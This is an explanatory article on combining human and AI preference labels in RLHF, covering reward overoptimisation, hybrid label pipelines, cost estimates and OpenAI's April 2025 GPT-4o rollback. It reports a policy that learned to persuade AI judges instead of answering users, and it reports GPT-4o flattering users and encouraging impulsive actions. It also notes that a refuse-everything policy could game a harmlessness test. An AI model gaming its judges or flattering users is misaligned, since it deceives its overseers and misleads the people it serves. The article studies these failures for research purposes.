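The developer can instead weight the labels by source, multiplying the loss on each human label by some number w. The sympathetic share becomes

(300 + 40w) / (1,000 + 50w),

which passes 50% when w is above about 13. At such weights, one careless human label counts as much as 13 of the judge's. In RLTHF, repeating each human label even eight times led to overfitting. Debiased DPO uses the human labels differently, to estimate the judge's bias instead of outvoting it.

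A third option is to split the labelling by domain, as in Constitutional AI, where people compared responses for helpfulness and a model compared them for harmlessness. Each source then labels the quality it is better at judging, but no label shows how to weigh one quality against the other. If the panicking user asks how many of a friend's sedatives to take before the talk, the helpfulness labels favour a direct answer, while the harmlessness labels favour a cautious one.

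The more consistent source of labels may also gain unintended influence. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, labels that favour one kind of response 73% of the time produce a score difference of about 1.0, while labels that favour it 95% of the time produce a difference of about 2.9. An AI judge that applies its criteria consistently can therefore have nearly three times the effect of people who often disagree, even if both provide the same number of labels.

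Finally, the developer can keep a separate reward for each source or quality and add them during training:

total reward = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …

This lets developers put the rewards on a common scale and change the weights without refitting any reward model. It also makes the result sensitive to those weights.

### How one signal can override another

Suppose the user now shares the finished slides and asks whether they are ready. One slide contains a serious mistake. Response A praises the structure and points out the mistake. Response B calls the slides brilliant. The scores below are invented.

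| Reward | Response A | Response B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reward, from trained labellers | 2.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| Predicted thumbs-up from users | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2.0 |
| Warm tone, scored by a judge | 1.0 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

A leads B by 1.0 on the main reward, which has a weight of 1. Adding only the thumbs-up reward, with a weight of 0.3, cuts that lead to 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. Adding only the tone reward, with a weight of 0.4, also cuts it to 0.4. A developer who tested each change separately would have approved both, but adding both gives 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so B wins.

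This can change the policy abruptly. If β is 0.1 and responses A and B start out equally probable, the best solution to the penalised training objective makes A about 55 times as probable as B when A's reward is 0.4 higher, but B about 7 times as probable as A when B's reward is 0.2 higher. To stop a pleasant tone from compensating for a missed error, the developer can give every response that fails an accuracy check the same low reward, whatever its other scores.

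### What developers disclose about the mix

In their 2022 research papers, Anthropic reported the number of human and model comparisons used for Constitutional AI, and OpenAI reported the size of its comparison set for InstructGPT. More recent accounts of commercial models, including Anthropic's announcement of its 2026 constitution, give less detail.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tunes a model on good responses written by people or by existing models, then runs reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources. The rewards measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI, the choice of rewards and their relative weights shape the model's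 behaviour.

The account doesn't give the number of rewards or their weights, which rewards rest on human labels and which on a model judge, or how often people check the judge. OpenAI says the system cards it publishes with major launches cover safety testing, which can show how the finished model behaves without showing whose preferences trained it. Smaller updates can also change the mix, and OpenAI admitted that its release notes for one in April 2025 gave too little detail about what had changed.

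Developers who release their data or methods make their mix of human and AI labels easier to examine. Skywork released its curation procedure, but only for reward models, and outsiders still have little basis for comparing the mixes behind the leading chat models.

### Why good labels can produce a bad policy

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a judge's score into three parts:

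judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias instead of the true quality. Even a bias that is negligible in the labelled data can come to dominate, because training makes whatever scores well more common.

For example, suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the starting policy's responses has a certain flaw, and that the judge mistakenly scores these responses 1 point higher than the rest. An audit of 500 pairs covers 1,000 responses, so it will include one flawed response on average and has a 37% chance of including none. The judge could therefore pass easily. But with β at 0.1, fully optimizing the training objective multiplies the odds of a flawed response by about 22,000, so flawed responses make up about 96% of what the trained policy writes.

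Real training may stop well before reaching that solution, and a policy can't be rewarded for a flaw it never produces. Still, the calculation shows why an error rate measured before training may provide little information about the trained policy.

### The overoptimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as training continues. Human labels would have cost too much, so the OpenAI team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs, and the team fitted smaller reward models to most of those labels. They then trained policies on the smaller models' scores and checked the policies' responses with the gold model.

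The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d × (a − b × log d).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which is the average over the policy's responses of log[π/π_ref], the quantity that the drift penalty multiplies. The constant a sets the initial gain and b sets how quickly that gain turns into a loss. The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, chosen for illustration, it has these values:

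| d | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.1 |

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so policies could train against them for longer before getting worse. More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to responses unlike those on which the reward model was fitted. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random error alone would not explain the fall. If noise accounts for a quarter of the variance in the scores, about a quarter of the apparent improvement is false, but true quality still rises.

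The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's verdicts are used in place of the true reward. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse. In his lecture slides, Lambert says that in practice the training run looks healthy because the reward keeps climbing, while results on other tests peak and then get worse.

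Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a policy can safely move for a given number of labels. They derived, and then confirmed in simulations with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, that the largest achievable gain grows roughly with

√(log M),

where M is the number of comparisons. The KL divergence that the labels can support grows with log M. Ten times as many labels therefore add only about 2.3 to it, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 labels raises the achievable gain by about 12%.

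This is discouraging for a developer who hopes that millions of cheap labels will make long training safe. The theory is also optimistic about those labels, because it allows for random noise but not for a judge with a consistent bias. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, and they left tests with human labels to future work.

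### Policies that exploit model judges

Using a stronger judge helps, but in recent experiments policies have exploited strong judges too. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems with a judge that was given each solution but not the correct answer. With one mid-sized judge, the share of test answers it accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a larger judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%.

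Rewarding the same policy for correct answers didn't clearly improve it either, so the policy may have had little to gain from such a short training run. But that reward didn't cause the same fall in accuracy.

A judge's accuracy on existing responses doesn't fully predict how safe it is to use as a reward. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared a judge that was 97.9% accurate with one that was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one, although the researchers had planted the weaknesses in the starting policies.

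The most worrying result for automated checks comes from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026). They used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it, some of which scored directly while others reasoned first. On a fixed test set, a direct judge with a rubric scored 89.7 for agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect, and a smaller reasoning judge scored 89.3. But policies trained with the direct judge ended up with poor scores from the gold judge, while those trained with the reasoning judge earned very high ones.

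The high gold scores were misleading. When the researchers read about 100 responses from one policy trained with a reasoning judge, they found that it had learned to persuade judges instead of doing what users had asked, and it did this in every response. The same policy, with only 8 billion parameters, won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a well-known benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against the trick did not stop it.

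A developer whose final check was a second, stronger model would therefore have approved this policy, but reading the responses exposed the problem.

### Fresh labels during training

One remedy is to stop training before the policy has moved too far, label its current responses, refit the reward model and continue. In the illustrative curve above, a single stretch of training to a distance of 8 gives a gold score of 1.3. Two stretches of 4, with a new reward model in between, give 1.8 each, or 3.6 in total. Gao and colleagues derived the general version, in which splitting the training into k rounds adds

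b × d × log k

to the final score. The derivation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up, so the benefit can't continue indefinitely as the rounds get shorter.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of iterated RLHF. A 7-billion-parameter reward model took the place of human labellers and produced new preferences for 1,000 prompts in each round. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Fitting each reward model to the labels from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model each round was also safer than continuing from the last policy, which often failed to recover from early mistakes.

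Fresh judge labels are inexpensive, but they won't help if the policy has learned to exploit that judge, because the judge will approve the new responses too. Some of the fresh labels need to come from people who haven't seen the judge's verdicts. These labels can then be used to correct the reward model or the judge's instructions. According to Manning, repeated training on a single model's unfiltered output can also degrade the models trained on it, which is another reason to keep human data in the mix.

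When new labels are unavailable, the developer can give more weight to old labels on responses that the current policy is likely to write. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann and Ishida (2025) refit the reward model this way several times during training and report significantly better policies on summaries and chat. The method has the same limits as the reweighting in debiased IPO.

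### Limits on drift and held-out human labels

A stronger drift penalty limits how far the policy can move. In the example with the 1-in-1,000 flaw, doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the flawed share from 96% to about 13%. But the penalty also restrains good changes. Gao and colleagues found that it had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. In the Meta and Yale experiments, a penalty did not stop policies from exploiting the direct judges.

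To know when to stop, the developer needs human labels that are not used in training. Suppose the judge and a group of people each compare 500 of the policy's responses with the starting model's at three points in training. The figures are invented.

| Point in training | Judge prefers the policy | People prefer the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 58% |
| Middle | 70% | 61% |
| Late | 80% | 57% |

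The fall in the human figure from 61% to 57% could be due to chance, since each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones is much clearer evidence. It grows from 2 points to 23, so most of the late improvement exists only in the judge's scores. The same prompts can be used throughout, but people have to label new responses each time.

Like an audit sample, the held-out set must not be used to develop the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a project in which developers tuned a judge until it matched human labels exactly on 80% of a set of 15 code repositories. On the full set of 54, the same judge matched 51.9%. If the 15 were part of the 54, it matched only about 41% of the other 39. Using one held-out set to choose among many reward weights or stopping points gradually causes the same overfitting.

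### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, many of them for personal advice.

The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable responses, and memory seemed to make sycophancy worse in some cases. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI account from a few days earlier,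 says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so this one relied partly on the same kind of rating that the new reward had trained the model to earn. This made it poorly suited to detecting that the reward had pushed the model too far towards pleasing users.

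Before each release, OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to the model at length. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the model despite these concerns because the numbers were favourable and the signals from users were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

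The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI has not published the reward weights or an experiment that removes one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the trouble came from user ratings. These are human labels, but they record whether a response pleased someone at the time, so the model learned to please users. More human feedback would not have helped if it had measured the same thing.

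Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

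## How hybrid pipelines compare with training on human labels alone

Human labels don't guarantee a better model. OpenAI linked GPT-4o's sycophancy to thumbs-up ratings, which came from people. Comparing a hybrid pipeline with human labels alone requires training two models that differ only in their labels, and very few studies have done this.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison between a hybrid pipeline and human labels alone uses the same base model, prompts, responses and training method for both. If the hybrid pipeline's responses come from a stronger model, the model it trains may perform better because it learned from better text, even if its labels are poor.

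Human and AI labellers also need to answer the same kind of question. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared separate ratings of two responses with direct rankings of the same pair. The ratings and rankings disagreed in 60% of comparisons for both human and AI labellers, and the choice between the two methods strongly affected how the trained models performed in evaluation.

A comparison on a fixed budget can give each method the same number of labels or the same amount of money. The first shows which labels are better, and the second also takes their price into account. If a human label costs $1 and a model label costs one cent, $10,000 buys 10,000 human labels or a million model labels.

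The evaluator should be independent of the AI judge that labelled the hybrid pipeline's data, because the hybrid model has in effect been trained to score well with that judge. Human evaluators avoid that problem, but they will favour the model trained on human labels if they like long answers as much as the human labellers did.

Evaluators also differ in how often they call a tie. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a policy before and after reinforcement learning. Four model judges preferred the trained policy in 56.7% to 62.0% of comparisons. The majority of human annotators preferred it in only 50.7%, but they preferred the old policy in just 8.7%, and the remaining 41% or so were ties. Excluding ties, the trained policy won about 85% of the human majority verdicts and 83% of the judges' majority verdicts. The test was small and the annotators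 were not experts, but it shows that evaluators can agree closely and still report quite different win rates.

### AI labels against human labels

In the best-known direct comparison, from 2023, Lee and colleagues trained pairs of models from PaLM 2 Extra-Small on the same public preference data. One model in each pair learned from the original human labels and the other from PaLM 2 Large's labels. The data contained about 92,000 pairs of summaries and more than 40,000 pairs for each of two dialogue tasks.

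Human evaluators then ranked the responses, with three people assessing each item. For harmlessness, they marked each response as harmless or harmful. The baseline in the table is the same model before reinforcement learning.

| Measure | Result | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI labels beat baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human labels beat baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 47% |
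| Helpfulness: AI labels beat baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: human labels beat baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: AI labels beat human labels | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless responses: baseline | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless responses: human labels | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless responses: AI labels | 88% | 91% |

AI and human labels did equally well on summaries and helpfulness, within the precision of the test, and AI labels did clearly better on harmlessness. The harmlessness result needs some caution, because a model that refused every request would have scored 100%.

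AI labels did this well even though reward models trained on them were worse at predicting human choices. On held-out human preferences, reward models trained on AI labels scored 74.2% for summaries, compared with 79.3% for those trained on human labels. The scores were 67.8% and 76.0% for helpfulness, and 69.7% and 72.1% for harmlessness. A reward model's agreement with human preferences is therefore a poor substitute for training the policies and comparing their responses.

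A second experiment supports this. Lee and colleagues trained two summary policies on AI labels, one using a short prompt and the other a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning. The short prompt's reward model predicted human choices more accurately (77.9% against 74.2%), but evaluators preferred the detailed prompt's summaries 59% of the time. Changing the AI labeler's prompt made more difference than switching to human labels.

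Lee and colleagues also read the summaries and found that those from the human-label model sometimes contained invented details, such as an age that was not in the original post, while those from the AI-label model were sometimes less fluent. A blind check of 70 examples showed no significant difference between the two models in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

AI labels still improved the policy when the judge was no larger than the policy itself. With Extra-Small as the judge, evaluators preferred the trained summary model to the baseline 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% with the large judge. In another version, the small judge replaced the reward model and scored each response from 1 to 10 during training. This policy beat the baseline 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpfulness, but the researchers did not compare it directly with the model trained on human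 labels.

AI judgment also affected the human-label arm, because the researchers chose which version of each policy to evaluate partly by using a language model to estimate each version's win rate. This could have made the two arms look more alike than if people had made all the choices.

### How much a stronger model contributed

AI feedback often comes from a stronger model than the one that wrote the example answers used earlier in training, and some of the improvement might come from that difference. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that many open models of the time first learned from example answers by GPT-3.5 and then from preference labels by GPT-4.

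They trained several open base models in three ways, using the same prompts throughout:

1. Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
2. Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO with GPT-4's preference labels on the rest.
3. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, with no preference labels.

The second method generally beat the first, often by more than 10 points in win rate. But the third matched or beat the second for every base model. When GPT-4 wrote the example answers as well as the labels, the labels added little or nothing. Using Claude in place of GPT-4 gave similar results.

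The same model, with the same prompt, supplied the preference labels and picked the winners in the evaluation. This should have favoured preference training, so the success of plain imitation is more convincing. No person evaluated the models, however, so the result doesn't show that people would have agreed.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible cause with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. The preference labels contain no errors, but they only compare the student's own answers, so training has few good answers to reinforce, and copying the teacher works better. If the student sometimes produced answers above the 80th percentile, preference training could make it better than the teacher.

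The experiments included no model trained on human labels, and Sharma and colleagues warn against extending the result to RLHF. People find it easier to compare answers than to write good ones, so human preferences can teach a model something that human-written examples lack. For a language model, however, reading two long answers to compare them may cost more than writing one.

An evaluation of a hybrid pipeline therefore needs a second baseline besides training on human labels, which is a model fine-tuned directly on answers the AI judge writes itself. If that model performs as well as the hybrid, the developer could skip the AI-generated preference labels and use human labelers only for the qualities that imitation fails to teach.

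Both studies used models that developers replaced long ago. Current judges and base models are much stronger, so the old win rates can't be used to estimate today's gap between human and AI labels.

### Hybrids with a known human share

The next table compares mixed labels with complete sets of human labels, or with the closest substitute in each study. The human share is the percentage of training labels that came from people or a stand-in for them.

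| Study | Human share | Reference labels | Evaluator | Result for the mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | About 43% | Crowdworkers' choices | Crowdworkers | More harmless at similar helpfulness |
| Lee and colleagues | Full human set, plus AI labels | Original human labels | People | No significant difference |
| RLTHF, by Xu and colleagues | 6–7% | Human labels, 20–25% of them reversed by a model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ahead by 2.1 to 2.4 points |
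| Xia and colleagues, weak judge | 20% | A larger model's labels | The same larger model | Behind, 79.1% to 83.7% |
| Galatolo and Beloucif, DPO | 1% | HH-RLHF's human labels | Four annotators | Won only about 21% |
| Galatolo and Beloucif, IPO | 1% | HH-RLHF's human labels | Four annotators | Won 76.2% |

Constitutional AI comes closest to a fair test because it used real human labels in both arms and human evaluators, but Anthropic changed its definition of harmlessness between collecting the labels and running the evaluation. In the recent studies, nobody reviewed labels for the experiments, and the researchers took "human" labels from existing data or from another model. The table therefore gives little evidence of how a pipeline performs when real reviewers get tired, misread the criteria or copy the judge.

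The last two rows use the same 500 human labels and differ only in the training method, yet their results are opposite. IPO behaved erratically elsewhere in that study, so its baseline may have trained badly. A single comparison under one training method can lead to the wrong conclusion about the labels.

A hybrid pipeline also performed well in image generation. *DeDPO* (2026) combined human labels with a large number of model labels, correcting for bias much as debiased DPO does. It reports that the resulting image models matched or exceeded those trained entirely on human labels. The experiments covered only image generation and a particular set of labelling models, so the paper goes too far in calling this proof that corrected AI labels are a reliable substitute for extensive human labelling.

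The best share of human labels probably varies with the data. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes an earlier method, hybrid preference routing, that estimates how well a reward model would perform after training on each of many mixtures of human and AI labels. It then chooses the mixture with the best estimate. The experiments evaluated the reward models and their use in picking the best of several responses. They did not establish whether the same mixture would work best for DPO or reinforcement learning.

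### The quality of the human baseline

Data labeled only by humans usually contain one person's choice for each pair of responses. When Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, its researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time on average. If both groups were equally reliable and erred independently, about 75.5% of the labels would match the majority choice of a large panel.

Having three people label each pair and taking the majority vote would raise the match rate to about 85% but triple the labelling cost. If the errors are random, the majority label carries only about 1.9 times as much information as one person's label. Labelling three different pairs once each would therefore usually be better for training, though an audit or a final test may justify three labels per pair.

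The evaluators also disagreed with each other in Lee and colleagues' tests, where their agreement was between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). They probably shared some tastes with the people who had labelled the training data, including a preference for longer summaries. Both trained summary models wrote longer summaries than the baseline, averaging 161 and 164 characters against 132. When Lee and colleagues estimated how evaluators would have chosen between summaries of equal length, the margin by which each model's win rate exceeded 50% fell by more than half. Some of the extra length may have been useful detail, so the adjustment could remove real quality along with bias.

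Confident wording may mislead people in a similar way, especially when they have no time to check a claim. A model trained on human labels alone would then learn to sound certain, and hurried evaluators would reward it. The comparison therefore needs some evaluators who check sources or know the subject.

According to an abstract for a talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference, annotators often disagree because they hold different viewpoints, not because they make errors. If a company hires 40 labellers from two regions, the resulting all-human data set may represent its users less well than a hybrid data set whose human labels come from a broader group.

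A human baseline can also be weak because of its reward model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that ordinary reward models trained on human preferences generalise poorly to unfamiliar text and are easy to exploit. Strong LLM judges that reason before answering generalise better but take more compute to run. If one arm of a comparison uses such a judge during training and the other uses a small reward model, the result partly reflects the difference between the two.

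### How a hybrid can beat all-human labels

A hybrid can outperform training on human labels alone just because the judge predicts the majority's preference better than one labeller does. Suppose that, on 100,000 pairs, individual people match the majority 75.5% of the time, the judge matches it 80% of the time, and all errors are random. The all-human set then carries about as much information as 26,000 clean labels. In a hybrid with 7% human labels, the 93,000 model labels are equivalent to about 33,500 clean ones and the 7,000 human labels to about 1,800, for a total of about 35,300. If the judge matches the majority only 70% of the time, the total is about 16,700.

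*CoAct* (2026) proves a related result for adding AI labels to clean human ones. Let the shortfall be the gap between a policy's value and the best possible value. Then

shortfall with human labels alone / shortfall with both ≥ √(1 + N_AI × (1 − 2e)² / N_human),

where N_AI and N_human are the numbers of labels and e is the AI's error rate. With 93,000 AI labels, 7,000 human labels and e = 20%, the square root is 2.4, so the AI labels cut the shortfall by more than half. Having people label all 100,000 pairs, without errors, would do better still.

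Lee and colleagues added AI labels to a full set of human labels for summaries. The model trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, against 74% for the model trained on human labels alone, and the difference was not significant. With equal numbers of human and AI labels and an error rate of 22%, the formula gives a ratio of only about 1.15, a gain that could easily have gone undetected in the evaluation. Lee and colleagues suggest two untested alternatives. A developer could use far more AI labels than human ones, or train on AI labels first and then have people compare the improved model's responses.

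The theorem assumes that AI errors are random and equally likely in both directions, so it doesn't cover a judge with a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

Filtering can give the hybrid a second advantage. Suppose people choose the sympathetic reply in 800 presentation-style pairs and the brisk reply in 200. A reward model trained on these labels gives the sympathetic replies higher scores, so the 200 exceptions have negative margins. If those exceptions are labeling mistakes, dropping or reversing them makes the data set cleaner, and a policy trained on it may well beat the all-human baseline.

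### When the filter removes a minority

The same 200 labels might instead come from people who want brisk advice. The labels' margins would be the same, so the filter would delete these people's preference from the data. Reversing the labels would be worse, because it would record them as wanting the reply they rejected.

A win-rate test may not reveal the loss of minority preferences. For RLTHF, Xu and colleagues told the evaluating model to give "the ranking that the majority of humans would give". Reversing a quarter of HH-RLHF's labels raised the human-label model's win rate on this test, which the researchers take as evidence that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. This is reasonable evidence about majority preferences, but the test cannot show how the reversals affected preferences that differ from the majority's.

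Training on unfiltered human labels would not protect the minority either. The standard method assumes a single reward function for everyone, so when a clear majority prefers one reply, the trained policy almost always favours the majority's reply. If 80% of labellers prefer the sympathetic reply and 20% the brisk one, the Bradley-Terry loss sets the two scores about 1.39 apart. At β = 0.1, a fully trained policy would then make the sympathetic reply about a million times as probable as the brisk one if they began equally probable.

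Unlike filtered data, unfiltered data still contain the minority's choices. A developer can later train separate reward models for different groups, or give the model information about what the user wants. If the user writes "keep it short, I just need a plan", the 200 labels favoring brisk replies become useful. If they had been filtered out, the developer would have to collect them again.

A developer could tell slips from preferences by showing the rejected pairs to the same people again, without their earlier answers. People will often change a choice that was a slip, and mostly repeat one that reflects a stable preference. Recording who made each label also helps, because slips should be scattered across labellers, while a minority preference tends to cluster in particular people or groups. Both checks are inexpensive if the developer tests only a sample.

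Choosing which pairs people label raises the same issue. Suppose 90% of users belong to a large group and 10% to a small one, and the judge predicts the large group's choices correctly 90% of the time and the small group's 60% of the time. Nine of every 13 errors then affect the large group, so a rule that maximises the number of corrections may direct most of the human labelling to that group, even though each member of the small group is four times as likely to get a wrong label.

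*Who Should We Listen to More?* scores each allocation of human labels by social welfare, a combined measure of how accurately the labels represent each persona, or type of user. People label the selected pairs, an AI judge gives probabilities for the rest, and the policy is trained on both sets with DPO. The developer still has to decide which personas to include and how to weigh their interests, and the method doesn't protect groups left off the list.

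### What the savings look like

Assume, purely for illustration, that a human label costs $1 and a model label $0.01. Labelling 100,000 pairs by hand costs $100,000. A hybrid in which the model labels every pair and people review 7% costs

100,000 × $0.01 + 7,000 × $1 = $8,000.

This is a saving of 92%, but that figure leaves out most of the work of building the hybrid. The next table adds invented figures for that work, with staff time at $100 an hour.

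| Item | Hybrid | All human |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, as above | $8,000 | $100,000 |
| Second judgment with the order swapped | $1,000 | – |
| 80 hours writing and testing the criteria | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| 150 hours building the routing and review steps | $15,000 | – |
| Audit of 500 pairs with three readers each | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Three human tests of the policy, 500 pairs each | $1,500 | $1,500 |
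| Reward-model training, at $500 a run | $2,500 | $500 |
| Total | $37,500 | $111,500 |

The hybrid's cost rises from about a twelfth of the all-human cost to about a third. On these figures, the hybrid has $17,000 more in fixed costs and saves $0.91 per pair, so it is cheaper only above about 19,000 pairs. For 10,000 pairs, the hybrid would cost $29,400 and the all-human set $21,500. A developer who reuses the same system for several data sets can spread the fixed costs across them and break even sooner.

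Reviewers in a hybrid may also cost more per label, because routing sends them the hard cases. In the earlier simple calculation, a review price of about $14, which a specialist could easily charge, would raise the hybrid's cost to $100,000. If the all-human alternative also needs specialists, the hybrid keeps its advantage, and comparing its specialist reviews with $1 crowdwork would make it look too expensive.

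Published estimates also omit some costs. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that a summary label cost $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person, about 11 times as much. The model figure covered about 830 tokens of input and 61 of written reasoning at GPT-4's prices, processed twice to balance the order of the summaries. The human figure used Google Cloud's rate for 304 words of reading. The estimates excluded the cost of training annotators, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up the judge. Lambert's figures for 2026 imply that a human label costs at least 100 times as much as a model label, so setup and review now matter far more to a hybrid pipeline's budget than the model labels do.

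Rather than buy a larger data set, the developer could use part of the $74,000 saving in the table to have five people read each of the 7,000 reviewed pairs instead of one. This would cost an extra $28,000 and leave $46,000 for specialists or for labels from groups that the first set missed.

### Which tasks favour which labels

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends AI feedback for well-defined tasks with objective measures of success, and human feedback for values, preferences and situations that depend on subtle context. This common distinction is a sensible starting point, but the evidence doesn't always fit it.

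**Factual answers.** A model can check more claims than a person has time to, which favours a hybrid, but an AI judge may reward an answer that only sounds correct. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) notes that basic RLAIF made models more harmless but sometimes less correct, which led another team to combine human and AI feedback in HRLAIF. Unaided people can also miss factual errors, so giving labellers access to sources may matter more than replacing the AI judge with people. When a program can verify the answer, as with many mathematics problems, the developer may not need preference labels from people or a model.

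*CoAct*'s experiments fall in this category. They use school mathematics, competition mathematics and physics questions, where it is reasonable to assume that the reference labels are clean. That assumption isn't reasonable when labelers must choose between two styles of comforting reply.

In Lee and colleagues' study, AI labels did best against human labels on harmlessness, even though harmlessness depends on values. An AI judge can apply a written rule to every pair of responses, and the developer can correct the rule and relabel the data in a day. Critics reply that a flawed rule affects every label in the same way, while human labellers might have resisted it or noticed a harm that nobody had written down. These arguments favour AI labels for familiar kinds of request and human review for new ones. Helpfulness also needs testing alongside harmlessness, because a policy could otherwise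 score well by refusing requests.

Having experts label everything is the safest choice for a small data set in medicine or law. At an invented price of $20 per label, 2,000 pairs cost $40,000, not much more than the hybrid above. At 100,000 pairs the price is $2 million, and few developers could find enough experts anyway. Xu and colleagues add that hybrids are practical when a company's data are confidential, because its own specialists may be the only people allowed to read all of the data, and their time is scarce. But experts may also be the only people who can tell where the AI judge fails. If they review only the labels the judge is unsure of, they will never see a pair where it is confidently wrong about a drug interaction, so they also have to check some labels chosen at random.

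On questions of taste and values, the argument for human labels is about who has the authority to decide, as well as accuracy. Even if an AI judge correctly predicts what a community would choose, nobody has asked the community. Skywork's tests suggest that accuracy is also a problem, since unguided judges trailed people without AI tools by more on subjective pairs than on objective ones. The case for a hybrid is that small communities can rarely supply 50,000 labels. Without a way to extend a few hundred choices, developers may train on the majority's preferences instead.

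The community itself should judge whether the extension worked. Its members could compare the hybrid model with one trained only on their own labels, without knowing which is which. At $1 each, 500 comparisons would cost $500 and give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.
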